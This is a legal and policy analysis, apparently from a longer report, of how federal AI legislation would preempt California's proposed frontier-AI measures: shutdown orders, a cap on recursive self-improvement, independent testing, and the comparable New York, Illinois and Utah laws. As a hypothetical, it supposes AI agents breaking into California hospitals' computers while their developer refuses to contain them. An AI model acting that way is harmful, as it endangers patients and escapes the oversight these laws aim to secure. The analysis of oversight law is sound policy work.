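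Minimum safety standards appear to fall outside the clause. A rule requiring developers to isolate their test environments regulates what they do and does not require a disclosure, an audit or a report. California could enforce such a rule after an accident, but it could not require an outside expert to certify compliance beforehand. The agency also wants verified containment protocols. The state could require every developer to have a working shutdown mechanism, but a requirement for outside verification would fall inside the clause.

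A state **shutdown order** also appears to fall outside the preemption. Section 9(b) covers state "orders" only if they impose obligations on disclosure, auditing or reporting, and an order to turn off a model is not about any of these. The section that makes the federal emergency power exclusive applies only to federal officials. The summary on Trahan's website lists the same three areas as the scope of the preemption and does not include emergency powers.

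Whether the clause would block the **cap on recursive self-improvement** depends largely on how legislators write the cap. A limit on the computing power that AI agents may use for research without human approval would restrict conduct, so it appears to fall outside the clause. The clause would probably block a requirement for an outside assessment before an AI-designed model could start designing another. It would also block the agency's proposal for more transparency about automated research, at least where the research bears on catastrophic risk. California could then have a cap but few ways to find out whether a company was exceeding it.

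The savings clauses offer some ways around these problems. Besides laws protecting minors, they preserve:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules on how other companies and individuals use AI, as long as these impose no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI

The first of these would help Bonta continue his suit against OpenAI, and could preserve his ordinary power to subpoena a company he suspected of exceeding the cap. The second might let California tell businesses in the state to stop using a dangerous model, although that would not have stopped agents running inside OpenAI. The third could let the state buy AI only from companies that accept embedded evaluators. This would be weaker than a law, because a developer could refuse and give up the contract.

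### Could the federal emergency power displace California's?

The savings clauses limit only Section 9, so a company could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the rest of the act.

A company would have trouble showing that it could not obey both the federal and state governments. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to stop or restrict a model, but not to keep one running. A company under a partial federal restriction and a full state shutdown order could comply with both by turning the model off.

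The better argument is that the state order would obstruct Congress's purpose, though how strong that argument is would depend on what the Secretary had done. If the Secretary allowed only hospitals and utilities to use a model, because they needed it to defend themselves against hackers, and California then shut the model down entirely, the state would undo a deliberate federal choice, much as the airbag claim in *Geier* would have done. The same objection would apply to a state order that continued after the Secretary had lifted the federal one, because the bill requires the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed.

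If the Secretary had not acted, the company's case would be weaker. It could argue that Congress wanted one official to make these decisions, with set deadlines and review by a single court. But the Act's detailed preemption clause does not mention emergency powers, and a state acting in an emergency would be pursuing the same goal as the federal law. California's case would be even stronger if it acted against a danger too small for a federal order, such as AI agents breaking into a few companies' servers.

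Minimum standards and the cap could face a similar challenge. Under the bill, verifiers would weigh benefits against risks, so a developer could argue that Congress deliberately chose a balance that a stricter state limit would upset.

California could reduce the danger by issuing only short-term shutdown orders that end whenever the Secretary issues or lifts an order for the same model. But a Secretary who opposed state regulation could then end a California shutdown by issuing a very mild federal restriction.

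### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, the day after Newsom asked for "a floor, not a ceiling", Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision calls for "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws "more protective" than the bill. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would come later. It called the revision "her updated" act, so Obernolte may not have agreed to it. The text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

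| November proposal | July bill | Floor version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards | Probably survive, without outside certification | Survive if stricter than the federal rules |
| Independent testing | Blocked | Survives if stricter |
| Wider incident reports | Blocked beyond the federal duty | Survive where broader or faster |
| Containment protocols | Survive, but without outside verification | Survive, probably with outside verification |
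| Shutdown orders | Outside the clause, but open to a conflict argument | Probably survive, with less risk of conflict |
| Cap on recursive self-improvement | Probably survives, with little power to check compliance | Survives, probably with power to check |

The floor would help even the proposals that Section 9(b) doesn't mention. If Congress called its rules a minimum, a company would find it harder to argue that those rules strike a careful balance that no state can disturb. California would still be taking a risk if its rules directly conflicted with a federal emergency order.

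The "more protective" standard is easy to apply when two rules differ only in a number. California's current 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal 72 hours, so the federal deadline would override it. But suppose California required companies to report every escape from a test environment, however minor, within five days. That rule would cover more events than the federal one but allow more time to report the serious ones. If courts compared the laws as a whole, California could lose its longer list of events because of its slower deadline. If they compared each provision separately, California could keep its list, and the federal deadline would apply to the events both laws covered.

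Other rules are harder to rank. Publishing a full test report would give outsiders more information, but it might also show hackers how to attack the model. A shutdown order can protect people from a dangerous model but also deprive a hospital of a tool that protects its patients. Congress would need to say what the law should protect against, and "catastrophic risk" would probably be clearer than "safety".

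It is also unclear who would decide. Unless Congress says otherwise, judges would, probably after a company refused to follow a California rule or sued to block it. That could take years, and different courts might disagree. Congress could instead give the decision to a federal agency. The law on electronic fund transfers, for example, lets a federal consumer agency determine whether a state rule gives greater protection. For AI, the obvious choice would be the new Under Secretary, who would know the subject but would work for the department that Trump told to list onerous state AI laws.

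California would be safest if its law stayed in force until a court found it weaker than the federal one. SB 53 already has a narrower test of this kind, in which a state office decides whether federal incident reporting is at least roughly as strict as California's. The federal 72-hour rule would very likely pass, so the two governments might not fight over incident reporting.

### After the November elections

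The July bill made little progress. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 1 September Trahan urged the committee to take it up, calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). Two weeks later she and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, pressed House leaders to act on AI immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

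H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then. Smith (2026) thinks the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

That standard may not be Trahan's, since Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of her deal with Obernolte. Her move to a federal floor may make the bill easier for Democrats to accept, because many of them objected to the June draft's preemption.

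She could lose Republican votes with the same change, because a floor would give developers much less relief from state laws. Companies that wanted a single national rule would also have less reason to support the bill. Democrats could pass a bill in the House without either group, but they would probably need some Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

Trump could also veto it. He wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides state laws, and a floor would let California add as many requirements as it liked. He might also dislike losing the freedom to choose which law to use against a dangerous model. But the bill would give his Commerce Secretary a clear shutdown power, which the administration lacked in June. Trump does not appear to have said whether he would sign either version. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would almost certainly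 need many Republican votes.

A bill like the one from July would now have more trouble passing Congress, and the president would be harder to win over to a bill with a strong floor. If neither became law, California could pass its proposals and no federal AI statute would displace them. But the state would have to build its own system of verifiers, and the federal government would still have no clear emergency power if courts struck down California's.

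## Would a California shutdown order survive in court?

If California orders a company to shut down an AI model, the company will probably sue. Judges will have no close precedent, so they will have to reason from cases about pork, private prisons and strip mines. If the order were based on clear evidence of danger, courts would probably let it cut off most of the model's users, but a federal agency might keep its access.

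### The hypothetical order

The following case is hypothetical. Congress has passed no AI law, and California has enacted Newsom's proposals. A San Francisco company runs a model in Texas data centers and serves customers nationwide, including a federal agency. AI agents running on the model break into the computers of several California hospitals. The state asks the company to stop them, the company refuses, and the state orders it to take the model down everywhere.

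Lost Coast Outpost reports that the recommended shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain an AI system that has gone wrong.

With no federal AI statute to override the order, the company would argue mainly that the order was unconstitutional. It would ask a federal judge in California to suspend the order while the case continued. The judge could rule within days, and would consider both who was likely to win and whom a wrong decision could harm. A company that had left agents inside hospital computers would be at a disadvantage from the start, even with good legal arguments.

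The order would bind the company in San Francisco, and California could ask a court to fine the company for disobeying. California officials have no authority in Texas, so they could not enter the data center there and switch off the servers themselves.

### Interstate commerce

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, made this point about the Trump administration's plans to sue states, in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). The hypothetical order doesn't favor California businesses, since it applies to a California company and the same law would apply to a competitor from Texas. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* also finds no such discrimination in the main state AI laws it considers.

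One of the smaller recommendations could cause trouble, however. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. In *West Lynn Creamery v. Healy* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts charge on all milk dealers because the state gave the proceeds to its own dairy farmers. Charging companies from every state but giving cheap computing only to Californian start-ups would invite the same objection.

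Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state firms alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. The state imports almost all its pork, so out-of-state firms would initially bear most of the cost.

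The Supreme Court upheld the ban by five votes to four, but the five did not agree on why. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) sets out how the justices divided on two questions:

| Justices | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Could judges weigh that burden against the law's benefits? |
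|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

A challenger needs five justices to answer yes to both questions, and the pork producers had four.

The AI company could hope for a fifth vote from Sotomayor or Kagan. They saw no substantial burden in the pork case because producers could change their pens, keep separate pork for California or leave the California market. The shutdown order leaves the company none of these choices, and its customers in Ohio lose the model along with those in Los Angeles. If either justice saw that as a substantial burden, the Court would have to weigh it against the order's benefits to California.

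California would still have a good chance of winning, because stopping break-ins at its hospitals is a serious local benefit. The company's best reply would be that the state could have cut off only Californian customers, since the *Pike* test also considers whether a state could protect its interest with less effect on other states. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argue that states have more freedom to regulate online services now that those services can locate their users. The company could use the same argument to demand a narrower order.

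That reply would work if the danger came from what the model told its users in California, but it fails if an AI agent running in Texas for a customer in Ohio can break into a hospital's computers in Fresno. So California would need evidence that the model is dangerous and of how it does harm.

Critics of state AI laws think *Ross* gives states less room than this. A commentary on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website argues that the case does not let one state deny a product to all Americans. It contrasts building new pig pens, which is feasible, with training two frontier models. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, similarly argues that some state proposals impose interstate costs far greater than their local benefits and leave developers few options. These arguments fit a permanent rule about training better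 than a temporary order, under which the company could bring the same model back once it had stopped the break-ins.

On the other side, Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, would abandon the balancing test and ask only whether a state intended to discriminate. California would win easily under that approach, but courts have not adopted it. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, counts a solid majority of justices in favor of keeping the balancing test. The Congressional Research Service thinks challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court applies it. Goldsmith and Volokh read the opinions differently, and the company would need a judge to agree with them.

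**Effects beyond California.** In *Ross*, all nine justices rejected a general rule, suggested by older cases, that a state can never control trade wholly outside its borders. Justice Gorsuch observed that many state laws, perhaps most, influence what people do elsewhere. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, therefore describes Trump's order against state AI laws as at odds with how the doctrine has developed.

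But some territorial limit remains. Denning says the Court left it to other parts of the Constitution, such as the Due Process Clause and the clause requiring states to respect one another's laws. American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, an advocacy memo, cites a footnote in *Ross* that leaves this question open. The Congressional Research Service adds that Chief Justice Roberts may have left room to count "sweeping extraterritorial effects" as part of a law's burden.

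The Texas servers and out-of-state customers matter most here. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California, but the order would stop a computer in Texas from serving someone in Ohio. California would answer that the company controls the model from San Francisco and that the victims are California hospitals. Those connections would probably be enough for the order to survive. If a Texas company's model had harmed only people in Texas, California would have little basis for doing more than blocking its use in California.

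The company might also face a conflicting order, for example if Texas told it to keep the model running for Texas hospitals. The justices did not say in *Ross* how courts should handle conflicting state orders. Goldsmith and Volokh would treat the conflict as one more burden to weigh, which seems sensible, but a judge might be much more worried by it than by a single order that is expensive to follow.

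Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a newer theory, under which courts would strike down state laws that undermine the conditions for a functioning union, even if those laws would survive the ordinary tests. It relies on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a new bus line run between Portland and Seattle because the route already had enough service. But that case may help California, because Justice Brandeis objected that the state was preventing competition, which he distinguished from regulating for safety.

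### The federal agency's access

Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, states may not discriminate against the federal government or regulate its operations directly. The doctrine can also protect federal contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at one nuclear site to claim compensation than for other workers. The shutdown order avoids this problem because it treats the agency like every other customer.

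Whether the order would directly regulate the federal government is a harder question. In 2019 California passed a law to phase out private immigration detention centers, which the federal government relied on in the state. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) that the law was probably unconstitutional because it would have given California control over how federal officials detained people. The AI company could argue that the shutdown order gives the state a similar veto over the agency's work.

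California would cite *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025), in which the same court let Washington State apply its minimum wage to detainees working in a private detention center. That ruling raised the contractor's costs but let it keep operating. A shutdown order would end the service, so the 2022 case looks like the closer precedent unless the agency can easily switch to another model. An agency could probably switch in a week if it uses the model to draft letters, but it might need months if it uses the model to defend a military network.

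The state could avoid most of this dispute by letting the company keep an isolated copy running for the agency, and a judge who sided with the company might order the same thing. Immunity protects the federal government's work, so it would not entitle the company to keep serving everyone else. But if the agents were running on the agency's own copy, exempting that copy would leave the danger in place, and California would have to ask federal officials to act.

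### Foreign affairs and national security

The company might also argue that AI is central to competition with China and that a single state should not interfere. Its leading case would be *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on them. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through negotiation and a voluntary fund. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the California law interfered with the president's foreign policy.

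The Court looked for a clear conflict with that policy and considered the strength of the state's interest. The hypothetical shutdown order looks much safer on both points, because it breaks no agreement with another country and protecting hospitals from break-ins is ordinary state business.

Other decisions also limit *Garamendi*. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court connected *Garamendi* to the long practice of presidents settling claims through agreements with foreign governments. It refused to let President Bush use a memorandum to make state courts follow an international court's ruling. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld a California tax method even though executive officials had objected to its effects abroad. A presidential speech about beating China would therefore not be enough to defeat the shutdown order.

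The first Trump administration made a foreign affairs argument against California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. A federal trial judge rejected that argument in 2020.

The Ninth Circuit has sometimes gone further than the Supreme Court in striking down state laws that intrude on foreign affairs. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue over old insurance policies. The judges did not require a conflict with a specific federal policy, because they thought California was really taking a position on foreign affairs. Officials would therefore be wise to justify a shutdown by what the model did to Californians. If they announced that they wanted to slow an arms race with China, the company could use that as evidence that the order was an attempt at foreign policy.

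If the president promised allied governments that this model would stay available for joint cyber defense, a total shutdown would conflict with an actual agreement, and *Garamendi* would become a serious obstacle.

### Acting before a hearing

The government normally has to give people a hearing before it takes their property or stops their business, but it can act first in an emergency. The closest comparison is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), about a federal law that let inspectors close a strip mine immediately if it endangered the public. Mine operators challenged the lack of a prior hearing, but the Supreme Court upheld the procedure.

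That law had several features California could copy:

- It defined an imminent danger as one reasonably likely to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could fix the problem.
- An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.
- A closure order expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine.

The AI company would argue that its case is different because a mine inspector can see an unstable slope, whereas a state official might have to rely on computer logs that experts interpret differently. The company could also permanently lose customers because of a mistaken order. These are good reasons to review the order quickly after it takes effect, but they would not usually require the state to let the agents keep breaking into hospitals while it organized a hearing.

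Review of a shutdown order would have to be quick. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before a full hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward.

The requirement that a company first refuse to act could help or hurt California. It gives the company notice and a chance to explain itself, even without a formal hearing. But if the state spends two weeks arguing with the company before issuing the order, a judge may ask why it could not hold a hearing in that time. A short video hearing, with a written decision the same day, would remove much of that objection except in the fastest emergencies.

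### A duty to publish test results

If California let the model keep running but required the company to publish its safety test results, most of the earlier objections would weaken because nobody would lose the service. The main challenge would be a compelled-speech claim under the First Amendment, like the ones xAI has made against Colorado and California.

The shutdown order itself would face a weaker free-speech claim, even though the model produces text. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close an adult bookstore that people were using for prostitution. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was responding to the prostitution. California could likewise argue that it was responding to break-ins. That argument would be harder to make if the state shut down a model for giving people information.

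The lenient test for factual disclosures, which comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), mainly requires that a disclosure rule be reasonable and not too burdensome. If a court agreed with xAI that this test covers only advertising, or decided that the required report was not commercial speech, California would probably have to meet a much stricter standard.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. It treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The judges suggested that a company could instead disclose whether it moderated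 a category of posts, without defining the category.

A safety report can contain both plain facts, such as a model's completion of 14 out of 20 hacking tasks, and disputed judgments about catastrophic risk. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a mandatory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because scientific bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Researchers disagree at least as much about catastrophic AI risk.

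California has better precedents for requiring factual disclosures. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about their prices. Several of the November recommendations look similar because they call for information that leaves little room for opinion. According to Lost Coast Outpost, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours.

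Keeping reports confidential gives a reporting requirement only limited protection in court. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), California argued that companies' assessments of risks to children would stay private. The Ninth Circuit answered that the state was still forcing companies to write them. Those assessments required companies to judge harmful content, so the ruling does not threaten every private report to a regulator. But a requirement to give a confidential opinion about catastrophe could still be vulnerable.

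The state could reduce the risk by having independent testers write the assessments and publishing them under the state's name. The company would then have to provide access and facts, but would not have to endorse a conclusion it disagreed with. It could still object to the publication of trade secrets.

### A cap on self-improvement

Suppose instead that California limits how much computing power the company's AI agents may use to design new models without human approval. The current model would stay online, so the federal agency would keep its service and have little to object to unless it is paying for the research. The foreign affairs argument would be much the same as before, though the company could argue more plausibly that a long-lasting cap would help China catch up.

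A cap changes the due process question more. Caps are not usually emergency measures, so an official should have time to hold a hearing before setting one for a particular company. If the Legislature set the same numerical limit for every company by statute, it would not have to give each one a hearing.

A cap has some advantages over the shutdown order under the Commerce Clause. States routinely regulate what happens in laboratories within their borders, and nobody outside California would lose a product they already use. But the state would have to justify a cap with a prediction, whereas the shutdown order responds to break-ins that have already happened. A company could argue that the burden is excessive because a cap might delay useful medical or security tools to prevent an accident that would never have happened.

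The company could also move its laboratory to Texas. California might then ban the sale of any model designed in violation of the cap. That ban would look much more like the pork law, because the state would be regulating in-state sales based on how the producer made the product. The company could leave the California market and keep selling elsewhere. However, the objection in the Yale Journal on Regulation commentary would be stronger here, because the company would have to either train a separate model for California or give up a very large market.

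Finally, the company might argue, as xAI has, that designing a model is speech. Courts have treated computer code as protected expression, but they have also let governments regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function. A cap on computing power would restrict speech even less, since the company's engineers could still publish whatever they liked. The state would have a much harder time defending a ban on publishing research into self-improvement.

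### Which powers are safest

The following ranking runs from least to most exposed, and assumes careful drafting and no new federal law.

| Rank | Power | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require a working shutdown mechanism and secure test environments | Cost to companies outside California |
| 2 | Require factual incident reports and computing figures | Compelled speech |
| 3 | Require independent testing, with confidential results | Access to company property and trade secrets |
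| 4 | Order a shutdown for Californian customers only | No prompt hearing |
| 5 | Cap recursive self-improvement | Burden on interstate trade |
| 6 | Order a nationwide shutdown | Reach beyond California, federal contracts and no prompt hearing |
| 7 | Make companies publish their own judgments about catastrophic risk | Compelled speech |

Independent testing ranks third partly because of *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). The Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property when it gave union organizers a right to enter their land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally would not count as takings. An evaluator embedded in a company for months is more intrusive than an inspector who visits for a day. The state would face less legal risk if it limited evaluators' access to what the tests require.

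Where a minimum safety standard falls on the list depends on what it requires. A requirement to isolate test environments belongs near the top, but a standard that dictated what a model may tell users about a political subject would be at least as vulnerable in court as anything at the bottom.

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly certain. Courts have long allowed states to require safety equipment, and the Ninth Circuit has recently ruled against several California laws that made companies express contested opinions. The order in the middle is much less certain because nobody has seen the text of a bill. A cap could easily become riskier than a nationwide shutdown if the Legislature set it very low or applied it to companies with no operations in California. A nationwide shutdown could rank as less risky if the law required evidence of harm to Californians, exempted isolated federal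 systems and guaranteed a hearing within days.

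## Laws in other states and the case for one national rule

The main argument for preemption is that companies face a patchwork of conflicting state AI rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. That count covers AI laws of all kinds. Only three states had enacted safety laws for frontier developers by July 2026, when Illinois joined California and New York.

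Those three laws are a good test of the argument because state reporting requirements for frontier developers are among the White House's main targets for preemption, according to an article in Just Security.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that she negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026.

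The amendment brought the act much closer to SB 53. The earlier version counted a developer as large if it spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic incident from 100 to California's figure of more than 50.

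Illinois legislators copied most of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act from the other two states' laws and added a compulsory yearly audit, which neither of those states has. The Illinois House passed the act unanimously in May (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The terms below for the two newer laws come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

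| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
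| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### One compliance program or three

A company that earns $2 billion a year and sells a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois could write a single safety framework for all three states. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for the framework, including the dangerous capabilities, model weights and internal use that California's SB 53 covers. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so a framework written for New York would also work for Illinois. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence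 Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except for the Illinois audit.

The company could also use one procedure for incidents, because all three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. It could meet every deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. It would have to send the report to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Reporting to four offices is inconvenient, but New York and Illinois require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

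Some duties would need separate work. New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, it will require developers to hire an auditor in which they have no financial interest, give that auditor the unredacted documents, and publish the report within 30 days, with any necessary redactions.

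None of the three laws seems to forbid anything that another requires, so a company can obey all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. The burden comes from duplication, which can also increase penalties. A company that failed to report one incident could owe up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. If it had broken all three laws before, the maximum would be $7 million.

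Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national compliance standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits the texts better for now, but the laws could diverge without a new statute because New York's office can consider adding its own reporting requirements.

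The states have also left room for a federal rule. California and New York would accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports, though New York would still want copies. Illinois goes further and would treat compliance with a suitable federal law as compliance with its own act, but only if the federal law also required independent audits. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected California's provision on incident reports to invite a federal reporting standard. Congress could remove much of the duplication without preempting state laws by passing a strict enough standard.

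Illinois, like California, stops its cities from regulating frontier models. So both states accept that one rule can be better than many, at least within their borders. But both have a state law that applies instead of local ones, whereas the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

### How the November proposals would widen the gap

Newsom's recommendations would end much of this similarity. Some of the differences would be easy to manage. If California required reports within 48 hours and covered more kinds of incident, a company could follow California's rules in all three states and report more than the other two require.

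A new definition of a large developer would cause more trouble. If California defined large developers by their spending on AI, a start-up with little revenue could face the full set of duties there but only the light ones in New York and Illinois. New York dropped its own spending test to match California, so it would have to decide whether to change its law again.

Testing rules could also conflict. California wants independent organizations to assess models during training, development and deployment, while Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a company complies with the law. One organization could perhaps do both, but if California assigned the testers itself to keep them independent, Illinois might not accept them, because its law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor. The two states could fix this by agreeing to recognize each other's assessments.

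The argument against a patchwork of state laws could become strong if states set minimum safety standards. A company can easily meet several states' disclosure rules by publishing the longest report any state requires, but safety standards may be harder to combine. Suppose California and Illinois each wrote a hacking test, and a model passed one and failed the other. The company would have to satisfy both states before releasing the model nationally, and engineers might have to redesign a safeguard to pass a slightly different test. This problem would not arise if only one state set standards.

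The other two laws contain nothing like the shutdown power or the cap on recursive self-improvement, so these measures would not conflict with them. The measures would still affect customers in every state.

Other states might copy California again, which would narrow the gap between their laws. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But New York's version matched it only after the governor negotiated with lawmakers, and Illinois copied the law and then added to it. Companies could therefore face several years of differing rules even if the states eventually settled on similar ones.

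### The Republican bill in Utah

Utah came close to having a similar law. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill's terms. Its computing and revenue thresholds, public safety plans and 15-day deadline for incident reports closely matched California's. Whistleblowers could have sued employers who punished them.

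Unlike SB 53, Fiefia's bill would also have required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and which minors could foreseeably reach. In the floor debate, Fiefia described a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January by eight votes to none, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state senate. It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", but gave no legal argument and suggested no changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the letter a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states.

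Days later, House Majority Leader Casey Snider had the bill "circled", which postpones a vote. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the bill never received a final vote. Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, but BillTrack50's legislative history ends in the House, which filed it on 6 March among the bills not passed.

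The timing suggests that the letter helped to stop the bill, though Utah's legislators may have had other reasons. The White House rejected the whole bill, including the child protection plan, even though Trump had told his advisers two months earlier not to propose preempting lawful state laws on child safety. The administration could have asked Fiefia to keep that part and drop the rest.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on 23 June and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. In November he was senator-elect, and he will join the chamber whose leader received the letter. Primary voters weigh many issues, so the result doesn't prove that Republicans in his district wanted an AI law, but it suggests that sponsoring one did him little harm.

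Other Utah Republicans also broke with the president. In February, Governor Spencer Cox said that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). By September he was asking Congress for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which were in Fiefia's bill. Trump dismissed such concerns as a "HOAX" and said the only safeguard needed was a president with a high IQ, according to Gehrke's *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (2026). The same day, KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reported that Utah's Senator Curtis wanted swift hearings with AI executives.

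Party does not reliably predict who supports preemption. Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote the June draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, signed the letter opposing it. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the draft's preemption clause in court. Supporters of preemption also disagree about what should replace the state laws. The administration wants light rules everywhere, while Trahan was willing to limit the states in return for stronger federal rules.

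### Four arguments for one national rule

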